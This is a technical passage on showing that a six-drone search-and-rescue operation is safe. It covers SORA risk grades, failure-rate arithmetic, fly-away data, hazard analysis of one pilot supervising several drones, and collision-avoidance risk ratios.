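The last lookup concerns containment, the measures that keep a drone from straying into neighbouring areas. The applicant has to consider the ground within 5 km, or within the distance the drone could fly in three minutes at top speed if that is farther. These drones could fly 4.5 km in that time, so the 5 km minimum applies. At SAIL II, a drone of this size needs only the lowest level of containment unless the neighbouring area averages more than 50,000 people per square kilometre, which is denser than most city centres, or a crowd of more than 40,000 gathers within 1 km. For that level, the designer declares either that no probable single failure would take the drone out of its approved airspace or that the chance of leaving it is below 1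 in 1,000 per flight hour.

### What each grade requires of the software

The SAIL determines how thoroughly the applicant has to meet 17 operational safety objectives. The ones in this table matter most for software and automation.

| Safety objective | SAIL II | SAIL III | SAIL IV | SAIL V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design considers system safety and reliability | Not required | Low | Medium | High |
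| Essential parts meet an airworthiness design standard | Not required | Not required | Medium | High |
| Automatic protection against dangerous pilot inputs | Not required | Low | Medium | High |
| Safe recovery from human error | Not required | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Evaluation of the crew's screens and controls | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Checks that the drone matches its approved configuration | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

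"Low", "medium" and "high" describe both how good a measure is and how well the applicant has proved it, and the overall rating is the lower of the two. For proof, "low" generally means that the applicant declares compliance, and "high" means that an authority or its delegate checks the claim. "Not required" means that the applicant need not show compliance, although EASA encourages applicants to consider the objective.

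At SAIL II, nobody has to demonstrate that the design considers system safety unless it includes a novel or complex feature with which the designer has very little experience. If the designer or the authority identifies such a feature, the designer has to state that a probable failure would cause minimal hazard, and support this with functional diagrams and a simple explanation. Mission software that divides a search among six drones may well qualify. A service should take the initiative in raising it with the authority, because the requirement applies only if someone identifies the feature.

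At SAIL III the designer has to assess what happens when each function fails. The reliability objective requires developers to follow a recognised standard only at SAIL V and VI, for software whose errors could contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic failure. Even at a lower SAIL, medium and high containment require a recognised development standard for software whose errors could directly send the drone beyond the safety buffer. The hill-farm search needs only low containment, so neither requirement applies to its mission software.

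SAIL VI is the only level at which the evaluation of screens and controls explicitly has to check the crew's workload in normal and emergency conditions. A service that gives one pilot several drones would have to go beyond this minimum.

### The failure rates behind the grades

Each step up in SAIL reduces the allowed rate of loss of control tenfold. *Alternative Means of Compliance*, from the Finnish transport regulator Traficom, sets out the full series, from one loss per 10 flight hours at SAIL I to one per million at SAIL VI. EASA confirms the figures for SAIL IV, V and VI. Its example for SAIL III allows one loss of control from technical faults per 10,000 hours and assumes that such faults cause a tenth of all losses, which implies a total limit of one per 1,000 hours.

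These rates connect to the target for deaths by a simple multiplication:

deaths per hour = losses of control per hour × chance that a loss of control kills someone

A drone that loses control once per 100 hours meets the target of one death per million hours only if no more than 1 in 10,000 losses of control kills an outsider. That rate is plausible over farmland. If a falling drone would kill anyone within an area of 2 square metres, and 50 people are outdoors in every square kilometre, the chance of a death is 2 × 50 / 1,000,000, or 1 in 10,000. Over a suburb with 100 times as many people outdoors per square kilometre, the drone would have to be 100 times as reliable to meet the same target.

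The table below applies the limits to the 12 aircraft-hours of the search. Its last column is 1 − e^(−x), where x is the expected number of losses.

| SAIL | Limit per flight hour | Expected losses of control per search | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| II | 1 in 100 | 0.12 | 11% |
| III | 1 in 1,000 | 0.012 | 1.2% |
| IV | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0012 | 0.12% |

A service that flew one such search a week at the SAIL II limit would lose control of about six drones a year. SORA allows this because the drones would almost always hit empty ground. It doesn't account for the cost of the aircraft, or the harm to a missing person who isn't found because the drone searching the right valley crashed. A rescue service therefore has good reason to set a stricter target than SORA's.

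EASA also states that the SAIL "is not quantitative". An applicant at SAIL II has to meet the listed objectives, but nobody checks that control is lost less often than the limit of once in 100 hours. Experts based the objectives on their experience with earlier drone operations, so the link between meeting them and achieving that rate is weakest for new kinds of system, such as six drones that share a search.

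In a 2024 consultation on rules for high-risk drones, several industry commenters said the thresholds at SAIL VI, the top of the scale, were arbitrary and too strict. One of these thresholds was 1 in 100 million for catastrophic failures. EASA replied that the thresholds follow SORA's safety targets.

### Several aircraft at once

SORA covers operations with one or several drones, but it has no formula to account for how many are flying at once. The ground risk table uses the size and speed of one drone, and the limits apply per flight hour. Six drones therefore get the same SAIL as one, even though the hourly risk to people below grows with the number of drones in the air.

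EASA distinguishes drones that fly independently under common management from drones that fly relative to one another, as in a light show. For the second group, it recommends that applicants look for failures that could affect several aircraft together and adapt SORA in consultation with the authority. The search could belong to either group. The drones are largely independent if each has a fixed strip of ground, but each aircraft's path depends on the others if the mission software reassigns strips whenever one drone leaves to change its battery.

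EASA leaves collisions between two drones to future versions of the method and expects operators to have their own way of keeping their drones apart. In practice, the authority has to decide what extra evidence to require for six drones, and two authorities could reasonably reach different answers.

### The rule of three

An obvious way to show that a drone meets a limit is to fly it for a long time without losing control. Suppose losses of control happen independently at a constant average rate of r per hour. The chance of flying n hours without one is e^(−rn). Setting this chance to 5% gives:

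e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = ln 20 ≈ 3, and r ≈ 3/n

If the true rate were higher than 3/n, a clean record of n hours would occur less than 5% of the time. A clean record therefore supports a rate no higher than 3/n with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Rate to show | Hours needed without a loss of control | Six drones flying day and night | Six drones making one search a week |
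|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (SAIL II) | 300 | 2 days | 6 months |
| 1 in 1,000 (SAIL III) | 3,000 | 3 weeks | 5 years |
| 1 in 10,000 (SAIL IV) | 30,000 | 7 months | 48 years |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 570 years | 48,000 years |

Even a very busy operator would need years to log the 30,000 flight hours that SAIL IV requires (third row). The Las Vegas police made 10,000 flights in 2025. At 20 minutes each, those flights add up to about 3,300 hours, so SAIL IV would take nine years at that rate. A single loss of control raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so an operator that had one during its 30,000 hours would need about 47,000 hours in total.

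EASA uses the same rule. It accepts 30, 300 and 3,000 failure-free hours as evidence for SAIL I, II and III. It considers the approach infeasible for SAIL IV and above, although its table on crew coordination also allows it at SAIL IV. An operator can also start at a low SAIL and use its record to move up. In EASA's example, an operator with 3,000 hours and no loss of control moves from SAIL II to SAIL III and may fly over ground with ten times the population density.

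Flight hours count only if the flights resemble the intended operation. The tests have to cover the limits of what the drone will do in that operation, with the same procedures and crew training. Authorities may let operators combine their hours if their drones, procedures and training are equivalent. Ten rescue services with identical systems could collect 3,000 hours in six months by each flying one search a week, which is a strong reason to buy and configure drones together.

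### What a software update does to the count

The rule of three assumes that the system stays the same. After an update, the drone has a new failure rate, and any fault the update introduced has not yet had a chance to appear in flight. If developers change the mission software every four weeks, a fleet that flies 12 aircraft-hours a week collects only 48 hours on each version. On their own, 48 hours without a failure support a claimed failure rate no lower than one per 16 flight hours.

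Discarding all the earlier hours after any change would be too strict, since correcting a spelling mistake on the map screen doesn't affect how the motors respond to wind. EASA allows earlier hours to count after a change if the designer confirms that the change doesn't impair their validity. But that confirmation depends on an analysis of the change, which the flight hours cannot verify. The risk of error is greatest for small changes that look harmless, such as shortening the autopilot's lost-signal timer.

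Unlike a worn motor bearing, a programming error usually causes failures only under particular conditions, and may then cause them every time. If a fault appears only when a drone loses its signal during a mode change with a low battery, 3,000 hours of calm daylight flying may never trigger it, but it could appear in several drones on the first evening with bad conditions. The formula counts six drones flying together for an hour as six independent hours, but a common-cause failure can affect all six at once.

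Flight hours can therefore support a claim of 1 in 100, or 1 in 1,000 with longer testing. Stricter claims must rely mostly on design, analysis and tests that create rare conditions.

### The dispute over fly-aways

Most arguments about SORA's numbers involve little data. One exception concerns fly-aways, in which a drone leaves its approved airspace and the crew cannot regain control. DCRO, the Dutch association of professional drone operators, believes regulators greatly overestimate how often these happen. *Probability of a UAS Flyaway* (Franken, Metz and Zuidhof, 2025) sets out DCRO's case, which involves two different rates.

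| Event | Rate that the association attributes to JARUS guidance | Association's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Drone leaves its approved airspace | 1 in 1,000 hours | On average about 1 in 57,000 hours, from statements by the manufacturer DJI about six products |
| Drone leaves and the flight ends outside | 1 in 10,000 hours | One case in 1,411,183 hours, from 41 operators |

The association rounds its findings to 1 in 100,000 for leaving the airspace and 1 in a million for a fly-away. It gives the operators' rate as 1.4 per million hours, but one case in 1.4 million hours is 0.7 per million. The error overstates the rate, which weakens the association's own argument.

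A single event gives a very uncertain rate, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Even the upper limit at 95% confidence, about 1 in 300,000 hours, is some 30 times lower than the JARUS figure.

Traficom explains where such figures come from in its analysis of the previous version of SORA. It assumes that up to ten types of failure could make a drone leave its airspace, each occurring about once in 10,000 hours, for a total rate of one in 1,000 hours. It then estimates that the safety buffer contains 90% of the drones that leave, which reduces the rate to one in 10,000 hours. These are engineering assumptions, and the operators are right that they don't come from accident records.

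However, the figure of 1 in 1,000 is also an upper limit. A drone that leaves its airspace once in 57,000 hours easily meets it, and that record doesn't show that the limit is wrong. The association's stronger point is that regulators use the assumed rate to decide who needs extra containment, so an inflated figure leads to unnecessary equipment. Traficom partly agrees, having found that the older rules required enhanced containment in situations where it didn't significantly improve safety.

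The usual extra equipment is a flight termination system, which ends the flight on command, often by stopping the motors. Franken and colleagues argue that such a device is more likely to misfire and drop a healthy drone than to stop a real fly-away. The concern is reasonable, but they give no failure rates for these devices. They want regulators to stop considering ground risk in neighbouring areas when the operator is a professional. For operations at SAIL IV or below, that change would also remove the one requirement that can make developers follow a recognised software standard.

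The data have weaknesses, several of which the association lists itself. Operators volunteered the figures and benefit if the rate looks low. The results don't separate older models from newer ones, and some flights may have been counted twice. The Dutch members recorded flights, not hours, and the association converted these to hours by assuming that each flight lasted 20 minutes. If the average was 10 minutes, the rate for those flights would be twice as high. The association says that no national authority has published anything better, and asks for compulsory reporting with common definitions.

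### Do these logs apply to six autonomous drones?

According to Franken and colleagues, the association's members had no fly-aways between 2011 and 2023, although all of them lost control of drones on numerous occasions. The association credits trained pilots, who stepped in each time and prevented a fly-away. This reliance on pilots is the main reason to doubt that the record carries over to the six-drone search, where a pilot may be supervising three or six aircraft that are all out of sight, and the one in trouble may have lost its radio link.

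The paper also doesn't count those many losses of control. Its low fly-away rate therefore cannot show that a drone meets a SAIL limit, which applies to every loss of control, including a crash inside the approved area.

The flying also differed. Many of the contributing firms have names that suggest filming, surveying or inspection, which a crew can usually postpone in bad weather. Most of the aircraft were DJI products, whereas the search adds separate mission software. The most relevant evidence is probably DJI's figure that a dock-based drone leaves its airspace about once in 63,000 hours. DJI bases this on 5.4 million hours, though the paper elsewhere calls them flights. The figure suggests that a mature dock-based product can stay inside its boundary reliably, but it doesn't cover another developer's software or several drones sharing a task.

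The JARUS figure is safer to plan with. At one fly-away per 10,000 hours, a service that flies one search a week would expect one about every 16 years, and it can prepare for that at little expense. The service can also start collecting better data immediately by recording every loss of control, pilot intervention and boundary crossing, along with the software version, the settings and the number of drones in the air.

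## Identifying the hazards of one crew supervising several aircraft

Engineers use a hazard analysis to decide which rare conditions to test. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to harm when the surroundings are unfavourable. A drone that nobody is controlling is a hazard even if it comes down in an empty field.

Many older hazard analysis methods consider what happens when each part breaks. They work well for motors and batteries, but accidents can also happen when every part works as designed. Amazon may have had such an accident on 21 February 2025, while testing a contingency landing function on its 82-pound MK30 delivery drone in Oregon. According to the *Aviation Investigation Final Report* from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), staff placed a cart in the delivery area, then deliberately flew a second drone above the hovering MK30. The MK30 detected the drone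 and descended, hit the cart and came to rest on the ground. It then made an unplanned climb, began to oscillate and crashed. Amazon reported no earlier malfunction.

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the aircraft's failure to stay clear of an obstacle. It did not explain the climb or conclude that one safety function had interfered with another. But the sequence suggests such a conflict, because moving away from the drone above brought the MK30 closer to the cart below. A search drone that avoids a helicopter by descending rapidly could hit a tree in the same way.

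### From losses to requirements

Analysts can look for such accidents using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats safety as a control problem. They map who or what can give each command and what information they act on, then look for situations in which the command would be unsafe. *Hazard Analysis for Human Supervisory Control of Multiple Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Johnson, Kopeikin and colleagues, 2021) applies STPA to a general design in which software makes plans for several drones and one operator approves or rejects them.

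The analysis starts with the losses to avoid. Johnson and colleagues list the loss of the mission, of a life or of equipment. *RL-STPA* (2026), which analyses a delivery drone, adds damage to property. For the six-drone search, the list could be:

- **L1:** Someone on the ground or in another aircraft is hurt or killed.
- **L2:** The search misses a person it should have found.
- **L3:** A drone damages property.
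- **L4:** The service loses a drone.

SORA's targets cover only part of L1. The analyst then traces each loss to unsafe states, and each state to causes in the software, the crew or the surroundings. Every cause should lead to a testable requirement. The time limits below are examples that a service would have to validate with its own crews and terrain.

| Unsafe state | Losses | Example of a cause | Testable requirement |
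|---|---|---|---|
| A drone does not respond when the pilot takes control | L1, L3, L4 | Software: the mission software takes control back | The mission software requests no mode change until the pilot returns control |
| Ground stays unsearched without the crew knowing | L2 | Surroundings: a ridge blocks the signal and the drone flies home early | The map marks the unfinished strip within 5 seconds |
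| A drone has less speed or power than the crew expects | L1 to L4 | Surroundings: the wind is stronger than a drone with a disconnected battery can handle | The pilot sees the new speed limit within 5 seconds of the disconnection |
| A drone follows an outdated plan | L1, L2 | Crew: the pilot approves the plan too late | The software withdraws a plan as soon as a drone in it becomes unavailable |

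The battery example comes from a British police flight in 2020, which the Aviation Safety Network describes. One of the drone's two batteries disconnected shortly after take-off, and the software reduced its maximum speed. The user manual didn't mention this restriction, and the pilot didn't know about it. The drone drifted out of sight in strong wind, lost contact and hit the wall of a house while landing automatically.

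For each command, the analyst considers whether someone might fail to give it, give it when it is harmful, give it at the wrong time, or stop it too soon or too late. Johnson and colleagues give several reasons why an operator might approve a plan too late. The operator may not know that the plan has become urgent, or the software may revise it so often that the operator never finishes checking it. If each battery in the search lasts 30 minutes, the crew will make 18 battery changes in two hours, or about one every seven minutes. Software that reassigns the search strips at every change could easily keep the pilot busy reading plans.

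The full analysis produced 130 possible causes, 65 design recommendations and 64 open questions. STPA is useful for finding the conditions to test, but it doesn't estimate how often any of the causes will occur, so it cannot show that the search meets a safety target.

### When the pilot takes control and the drone does not respond

A survey flight in Wallsend, in the north of England, on 13 December 2019 shows how this hazard can develop. It appears to be the accident that Chambers and colleagues dated to 2020. According to *DJI M600 Pro* (2020), a report by Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), a 12.8 kg drone was climbing automatically when interference affected its compass. The drone switched to a mode that holds height but lets the aircraft drift with the wind.

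The pilot saw the error message and pressed the return-to-home button several times, but that function needed the position data the drone had just lost. About ten seconds after the error, the drone drifted behind some trees and out of sight. At 75 seconds, it hit the roof of a house and fell into the garden, where fortunately there was nobody. The radio link worked throughout, and the drone would have responded to the control sticks, but the pilot never moved them.

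The pilot had recovered the same aircraft from the same mode a few weeks earlier, but was already using the sticks at the time. Neither the pilot nor the observer had practised for emergencies since their training in 2018. The AAIB recommended that the Civil Aviation Authority require regular practice.

For the six-drone search, an analyst can follow the takeover command from the pilot's hand to the motors and ask how it could fail at each point.

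| Where it fails | Possible cause | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | The controller is linked to a different drone | The screen and controller show the same aircraft number, and the sticks affect only that aircraft | With six simulated drones flying, take over each in turn and check that the other five carry on |
| Radio | A ridge blocks the signal | The pilot gets a warning if the drone does not confirm the command within 1 second | Cut the link just before and just after the command |
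| Autopilot | Without a position fix, the autopilot refuses Position mode | The warning names a mode that still works | Remove the satellite signal, then request Position mode |
| Mission software | The software misses the mode change and requests OFFBOARD again | It sends no mode request until the pilot returns control | Take over in every mission state, at varied moments |
| Throttle | The stick is too low, so the drone descends at takeover | The pilot gets a warning whenever the stick is away from neutral after take-off | Take over with the stick low, centred and high |

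Testing takeovers at varied moments matters because a takeover can work during most of a flight but fail at one point. Chambers and colleagues found that the software in a working drone system ignored a switch to Position mode early in take-off.

The time limits need a physical basis. Suppose the crew keep the drones at least 30 metres from trees and masts. A drone flying at 10 metres per second and braking at 4 metres per second squared stops in:

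v² / 2a = 100 / 8 = 12.5 metres

The remaining 17.5 metres leave 1.75 seconds for the pilot to react and the drone to start braking. If the pilot takes two seconds to notice the danger and move a switch, the drone will hit the tree however fast the software reacts. Avoiding obstacles therefore has to be automatic. A takeover is more useful for problems that develop slowly, such as the drift at Wallsend.

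Johnson and colleagues point out that each new requirement also needs its own analysis. If the mission software must not send commands after a pilot takes over, and the pilot then loses the link, the software's recovery routine cannot help. The autopilot's failsafe has to work alone, and someone needs to test how it handles a takeover followed by a lost link.

### What supervision adds

For most of the search, the pilot watches and steps in only when necessary. Engineers call this having a human "on the loop", as opposed to "in the loop", where the person makes each decision. *Hazard Analysis for Human-on-the-Loop Interactions in sUAS Systems* (Vierhauser, Islam and colleagues, 2021) was the first of a series of analyses from this research group. It presents reusable hazard trees, diagrams that break a general hazard into more specific ones, for the points where people and drones interact.

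The trees were compared with recent incidents, and six experts used them to document hazards for various drone missions. The trees covered a wide variety of missions and helped the experts think of hazards. Six people cannot establish that the list is complete, but a rescue service can start from such a list and add hazards specific to its own flights.

**Divided attention.** If a pilot looks at each of three drones for 10 seconds in turn, a problem that sets off no alarm can go unseen for 20 seconds. With six drones, the gap rises to 50 seconds, in which a drone flying at 10 metres per second covers 500 metres. An unnoticed mode change is therefore more dangerous when one pilot supervises more aircraft.

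Alarms reduce this delay, but alarms from several aircraft can arrive together. In *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications*, Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues (2026) observed crews managing up to three drones on a Norwegian military course. Automatic messages such as "new detection" sometimes overwhelmed the operators, who then missed information or reacted late. Spoken messages may make this worse. In field trials by Li, Dolata and colleagues (2024), described in *Firefighters' Perceptions on Collaboration and Interaction with Autonomous Drones*, firefighters found visual interaction with a drone adequate but were overloaded when information came as sound. If a radio link shared by six drones fails, the search crew should get one message covering all six, with the most urgent aircraft listed first.

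**Unclear authority** sometimes delayed tasks on the Norwegian course, which split the work between a mission operator, who assigned tasks, and a vehicle operator, who handled launches, landings and batteries. Crew members couldn't always tell whether a colleague was giving an order or making a suggestion, especially after they had swapped roles. A rescue has a similar division. The incident commander may want a drone to stay over a ravine while the pilot wants to bring it back before its battery runs out. The service could let the commander choose where to search and give the pilot the final say over every aircraft, then test this rule in an exercise by having the commander ask for something unsafe.

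Stensrud and colleagues also report that the drones' automatic responses to lost links and low batteries worked reliably, but operators were unsure which sensor a drone would prioritise and whether it would continue its task. These findings come from observing a single training programme and do not include counts of how often each problem occurred.

### From simulated operators to real ones

A hazard tree lists what might go wrong, but testing is needed to find out whether it does. In *HIFuzz*, Chambers, Vierhauser and colleagues (2023) applied fuzz testing, which runs many automatically varied tests, to the actions of a drone pilot. An incident in spring 2023 helped prompt the work. One of their drones crossed a geofence for which nobody had set a response. It switched to Stabilized mode, which keeps a drone level but leaves its height to the throttle. The pilot had left the throttle slightly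 above neutral, so the drone climbed to 734 feet, above the legal limit of 400.

HIFuzz has three levels of testing. At the first, software imitates the pilot in a simulated flight by changing modes, moving the throttle or stopping the motors at different moments. At the second, people perform selected tests with a real controller, while the drone remains simulated. Tests at the third level use a real aircraft outdoors, after a safety review.

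The combinations of modes, mission states, winds, throttle positions and geofence settings came to about 160,524 possible tests. The team ran 700 of them, less than half a percent, with the simulated pilot. They sorted the results into nine groups and chose 29 tests for two of their own researchers to repeat. Four reviewers judged 19 of the 29 problematic, after discussing 12 on which they had first disagreed. The team picked many of the 29 tests for their abnormal results, so 19 out of 29 isn't a failure rate.

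Two of the faults were new to the developers. In one, the mission software didn't detect that the pilot had intervened, so the pilot and the software gave the aircraft conflicting commands. Chambers and colleagues compare this to the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents, in which software repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. In the other, the handheld controller let the pilot select OFFBOARD mode by mistake, after which the drone stopped responding to the sticks.

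The same action could also have different results. When the pilot used the switch that stops the motors in three tests, one drone landed immediately, as it should, one flew home, and one crashed after a conflict with the mission software.

The throttle problem shows why the tests need people. PX4 required the throttle to be fully down before the motors could start, but it had to be near the middle for a safe takeover, so the team had told pilots to move it during take-off. In the field, pilots nearly always did this but often left the stick slightly off centre because they were busy watching several drones take off. A simulated pilot would not have revealed that reason. The developers changed the software to allow take-off with the throttle at neutral, so pilots no longer had to move it.

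Field tests are also necessary. For several months, a fault in the team's system affected about one in seven real take-offs but never appeared in the simulator. Yet when the paper came out, the team had run no more than two of the HIFuzz tests outdoors.

The experiments are limited in other ways as evidence about the six-drone search. Each test flight used one drone, and the tester followed a phone app's instructions on what to do and when. The flights therefore show how the system reacts to a pilot's actions, but not whether a pilot watching three drones would notice a problem without a prompt. The test scripts can include a mission commander who orders a drone home after the pilot has taken control, but the team tested only the pilot's role.

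Later work by members of the same group tries to protect the drone from bad commands. *A Model for Mediating Multi-Modal Human Intent into Safe Maneuvers for UAVs* (Nelson, Alrajeh and colleagues, 2026) treats a spoken, gestured or on-screen command as a request. The drone checks the request against the terrain, nearby aircraft and its own flight limits, then carries it out, shortens it or refuses. In the paper's example, "go left" moves the drone at most one metre. The group has so far tested the idea only in a laboratory. It could prevent many mistakes, but a pilot may be unable to tell a refusal from a drone that is not responding. The drone should give the reason for every refusal, and the service has to decide which commands the drone may never refuse.

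### How many aircraft can one person manage?

Johnson and colleagues cite studies from 2007 in which one operator could control only four or five vehicles but supervise about 12. Newer results look more favourable. The *Meeting Summary* (2025) of the m:N Working Group ("m:N" means m people sharing N aircraft) covers a meeting at NASA's Langley Research Center. Julie Adams of Oregon State University presented experiments there with pilots of the delivery company Wing. Workload stayed low to moderate, and performance did not decline as the number of active drones rose or the number of nests (launch sites) went from 10 to 24.

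These pilots had an easier job than a search crew. The *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (2024) explains that software assigned and flew the deliveries. The pilots mostly watched for other aircraft and bad weather, and could do little except pause new departures or order drones to land at once. The researchers left the order to land out of the tests. Pilots answered more than 92% of questions about the situation correctly, but the tests did not include rescuing a drone that was drifting towards a house.

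Low workload alone is also poor evidence of safety. According to the m:N Working Group, pilots who handled two encounters with other aircraft had the lowest overall workload but were also less aware of the situation. Adams concluded that the need to communicate affected workload and performance more than the number of drones did. This is a concern for rescue services, whose pilots may have to talk to the incident commander, search teams on foot and a helicopter crew within the same few minutes.

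The number of drones matters more when they need help. Suppose each drone needs the pilot's full attention for two minutes in every hour, at random times. When one drone needs help, the chance that at least one of the others does too is:

1 − (29/30)^(N − 1)

The calculated chance is about 7% for three drones and 16% for six. The real chance is higher because the formula leaves out causes that affect several drones at once, such as a gust front or a failed radio link.

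NASA's Langley centre plans to reduce such overlaps by handing an "unhealthy" aircraft to another operator, who can then concentrate on it. In the search, two pilots might start with three drones each. If one takes a failing drone from the other and hands over their own three, the other pilot has five, more than the FAA typically allows. The service would need a third pilot in reserve, or a command that makes some of the healthy drones land or hover until the problem is over. The handover can also go wrong. At the same meeting, Chris Lyman of the US Army listed the difficulty of confirming that the person taking over has the authority to control the aircraft.

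Experiments that more closely resemble search work would need drones that depend on one another. The university research alliance ASSURE (2021) studied both loosely and tightly coupled tasks, but it did so with computational models, to choose which factors to test later with people and hardware.

### Can the pilot count as a safeguard?

The case for relying on the pilot is that people can deal with situations the developers never imagined. In August 2023, a wrong altitude reading sent one of the HIFuzz team's drones alarmingly close to the ground, and the pilot took over in time. The Dutch operators say similar interventions are why they have had no fly-aways.

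However, nobody has verified the pilot the way engineers verify software. In the logs from the first four days of drone flying after Hurricane Ian, Murphy, Manzini and Peres found only three missions without evidence of human error. Chambers and colleagues cite studies in which human error contributed to 65% to 85% of reported accidents with drones and similar systems. A safety argument therefore cannot assume that the pilot will step in correctly. These figures don't show whether a drone would be safer without a pilot, because they leave out the accidents that pilots prevented.

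A service can test the assumption that a pilot supervising several drones will catch failures in time. A pilot who catches nine out of ten reduces the rate of loss of control tenfold, which is the difference between the limits for SAIL II and SAIL III. To show a catch rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence, crews would have to handle 29 surprise faults without a miss, since 0.9^29 is just under 5%. The tests could run in a simulator over a few days, with the full number of drones, realistic radio traffic and no warning of which aircraft will fail. If crews miss one fault, the service needs 46 trials in total. If they miss more, it should give each pilot fewer drones or make the automatic response safe enough to work without help.

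## Showing that the aircraft will keep clear of one another and of crewed traffic

The six search drones have to avoid one another and any helicopter that joins the search. Aviation relies on several layers of separation, so that one can fail without causing a collision. For airliners, the layers are flight planning, air traffic control and an automatic system that warns pilots in the last minute before a possible collision. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) estimates that, with these layers, large jets have about one mid-air collision per 650 million flight hours, a rate nearly 100 times lower than in 1970.

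Small drones can have four layers of protection against collision: planned routes, shared traffic services, detect-and-avoid in flight, and last-moment manoeuvres. These layers protect the aircraft only if they don't all fail together, and a lost radio link or drones all returning home at the same time can weaken several layers at once.

### Planned routes and height bands

The crew can give each drone its own strip of ground and its own height. Before take-off, software can calculate the smallest distance between each of the 15 pairs of drones, with an allowance for gusts and position errors. Flight logs later show whether the allowance was large enough.

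A 200-foot ceiling leaves little room for height bands. If the lowest drone flies at 80 feet to clear the trees, the six heights are only 24 feet (7.3 metres) apart. If each height reading can be wrong by 3 metres, two drones at adjacent heights could pass within 1.3 metres of each other. The crew therefore also need to keep the drones apart horizontally.

A failed radio link can remove both kinds of separation. If all six drones switch to RTL (return) mode with the same return height and home point, they will converge on the same spot at the same height. Different return heights and landing points reduce the danger, but a climbing drone may still cross another's path. The service should simulate drones returning at the same time from many moments in the search, including battery changes, when one drone may be taking off as the others arrive.

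### Shared traffic services

A shared traffic service compares the planned routes of several operators and helps them resolve conflicts. *Transforming Aviation* (2026), from the US Congress's audit office (GAO), describes delivery companies near Dallas that coordinate flights this way. Conformance monitoring, an important function of the service, checks that each drone stays in its assigned zone.

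Field tests and simulations can verify such a service. After taking part in FAA-funded research, the traffic software company Unifly reported that these services can support safe separation when surveillance and communications are reliable enough (Unmanned Airspace, *Unifly completes FAA ASSURE A68 detect-and-avoid research work*). They may not be reliable enough during a search among hills. If a drone loses its link, the service may have only the drone's last position and flight plan. The operator should therefore file the return routes in advance and check that the service can reserve all six at once.

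### Detect-and-avoid in flight

Detect-and-avoid systems deal with aircraft that nobody included in the plan. GAO found that most US waivers for flights beyond visual line of sight rely on an ADS-B receiver for this. Drone companies told GAO that ADS-B can reveal an aircraft a few miles away. However, hills can block the signal, and some aircraft don't transmit one.

Cameras, microphones and ground radar can detect aircraft that don't broadcast their position, but cameras have trouble telling them from birds, and microphones also pick up wind and road traffic. Ground radar works at night but can have a short range and is hard to move. NRC Canada's *Transport Canada Airborne Detect and Avoid Flight Trials 2022/2023* (2024) concludes that every combination of sensor, drone and airspace needs its own assessment. A rescue service therefore shouldn't accept a sensor manufacturer's results from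 a different drone.

The effect of a lost link depends on where the avoidance decision is made. If the pilot watches traffic on a screen and steers the drone away, losing the link disables this layer of protection. A drone with its own sensors and avoidance software can still react. Testers can check this by cutting the link during an encounter.

A simultaneous return creates a different problem, because a drone flying home with five others could easily meet several at once, which crewed aircraft rarely do. Katz and colleagues describe how ACAS X, a newer family of collision avoidance systems, selects the manoeuvre whose worst outcome across all nearby aircraft is least bad. If two aircraft are equally close on opposite sides, it may select no manoeuvre.

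### Last-moment manoeuvres

*DAA for an Autonomous Delivery Drone* (Callari, Kamon and colleagues, 2026) describes a last layer of collision avoidance for Amazon's MK30. The onboard system can reliably detect aircraft that don't broadcast their position only within a kilometre, which leaves seconds to react. The drone moves up to 30 metres away from its route in one pre-programmed manoeuvre, flies parallel to the route and starts to return 20 seconds after the manoeuvre began.

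This needs no radio link, but it can create a new conflict. If two drones search along lines 80 metres apart and each dodges 30 metres towards the other, 20 metres remain between them. Airliners reduce this risk by coordinating: one aircraft's system chooses a manoeuvre first and sends the other a message such as "Do Not Climb". Katz and colleagues cite estimates that the airliner system TCAS cuts collision risk about eightfold when one aircraft has it, and about 62-fold when both have it and their pilots follow its advice.

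Instructions from different layers can also conflict. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after the pilots of one followed a controller's instruction that contradicted TCAS. In the drone search, a pilot might order a return just as a drone begins to dodge. The developers have to decide which command takes priority and test that rule throughout the manoeuvre.

### What the risk ratio measures

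Engineers measure how well an avoidance system works with the risk ratio:

risk ratio = collision risk with the system / collision risk without it

A ratio of 0 means that the system prevents every collision, and a ratio of 1 means that it makes no difference. Callari and colleagues simulated 10,000 encounters twice, once with the drone holding its route and once with it dodging. These are the results for the better of their two methods of choosing a direction:

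| Other aircraft | Collisions without avoidance | Collisions with avoidance | Risk ratio | Upper limit at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helicopters | 234 | 16 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | 118 | 12 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Ultralights | 62 | 5 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Hot-air balloons | 566 | 1 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| All | 980 | 34 | 0.035 | 0.046 |

The system prevented 955 collisions and caused nine new ones. The overall ratio overstates how well it would work in most airspace, because more than half of the original collisions involved balloons, which the drone almost always avoided. Without the balloons, the ratio is 33/414, or 0.08. The figure for helicopters is the most relevant to a rescue service.

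The result also depends on how much vertical room the drone has. When the researchers halved the vertical limit to 15 metres, the ratio rose from 0.035 to 0.127. Their simpler method did better, at 0.088. A search drone at 150 feet under a 200-foot ceiling has only 15 metres above it.

### The ASTM requirement

The standards body ASTM limits the risk ratio in its standard F3442, which covers smaller drones that meet crewed aircraft. ASSURE's *Detect and Avoid Risk Ratio Validation* (2024) gives the 2023 edition's limits for aircraft that do not broadcast their position as 0.3 for a near mid-air collision and 0.5 for a loss of "well clear", which means entering a larger buffer around the other aircraft. A system that meets the first limit may fail to prevent up to 30 of every 100 near collisions.

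ASTM published the current edition, *Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements* (2025), in May of that year. In July 2025 the committee began another revision to reconsider the risk ratios and explain how to comply with new probabilistic definitions of the events. A service should therefore ask its regulator which edition and limits apply.

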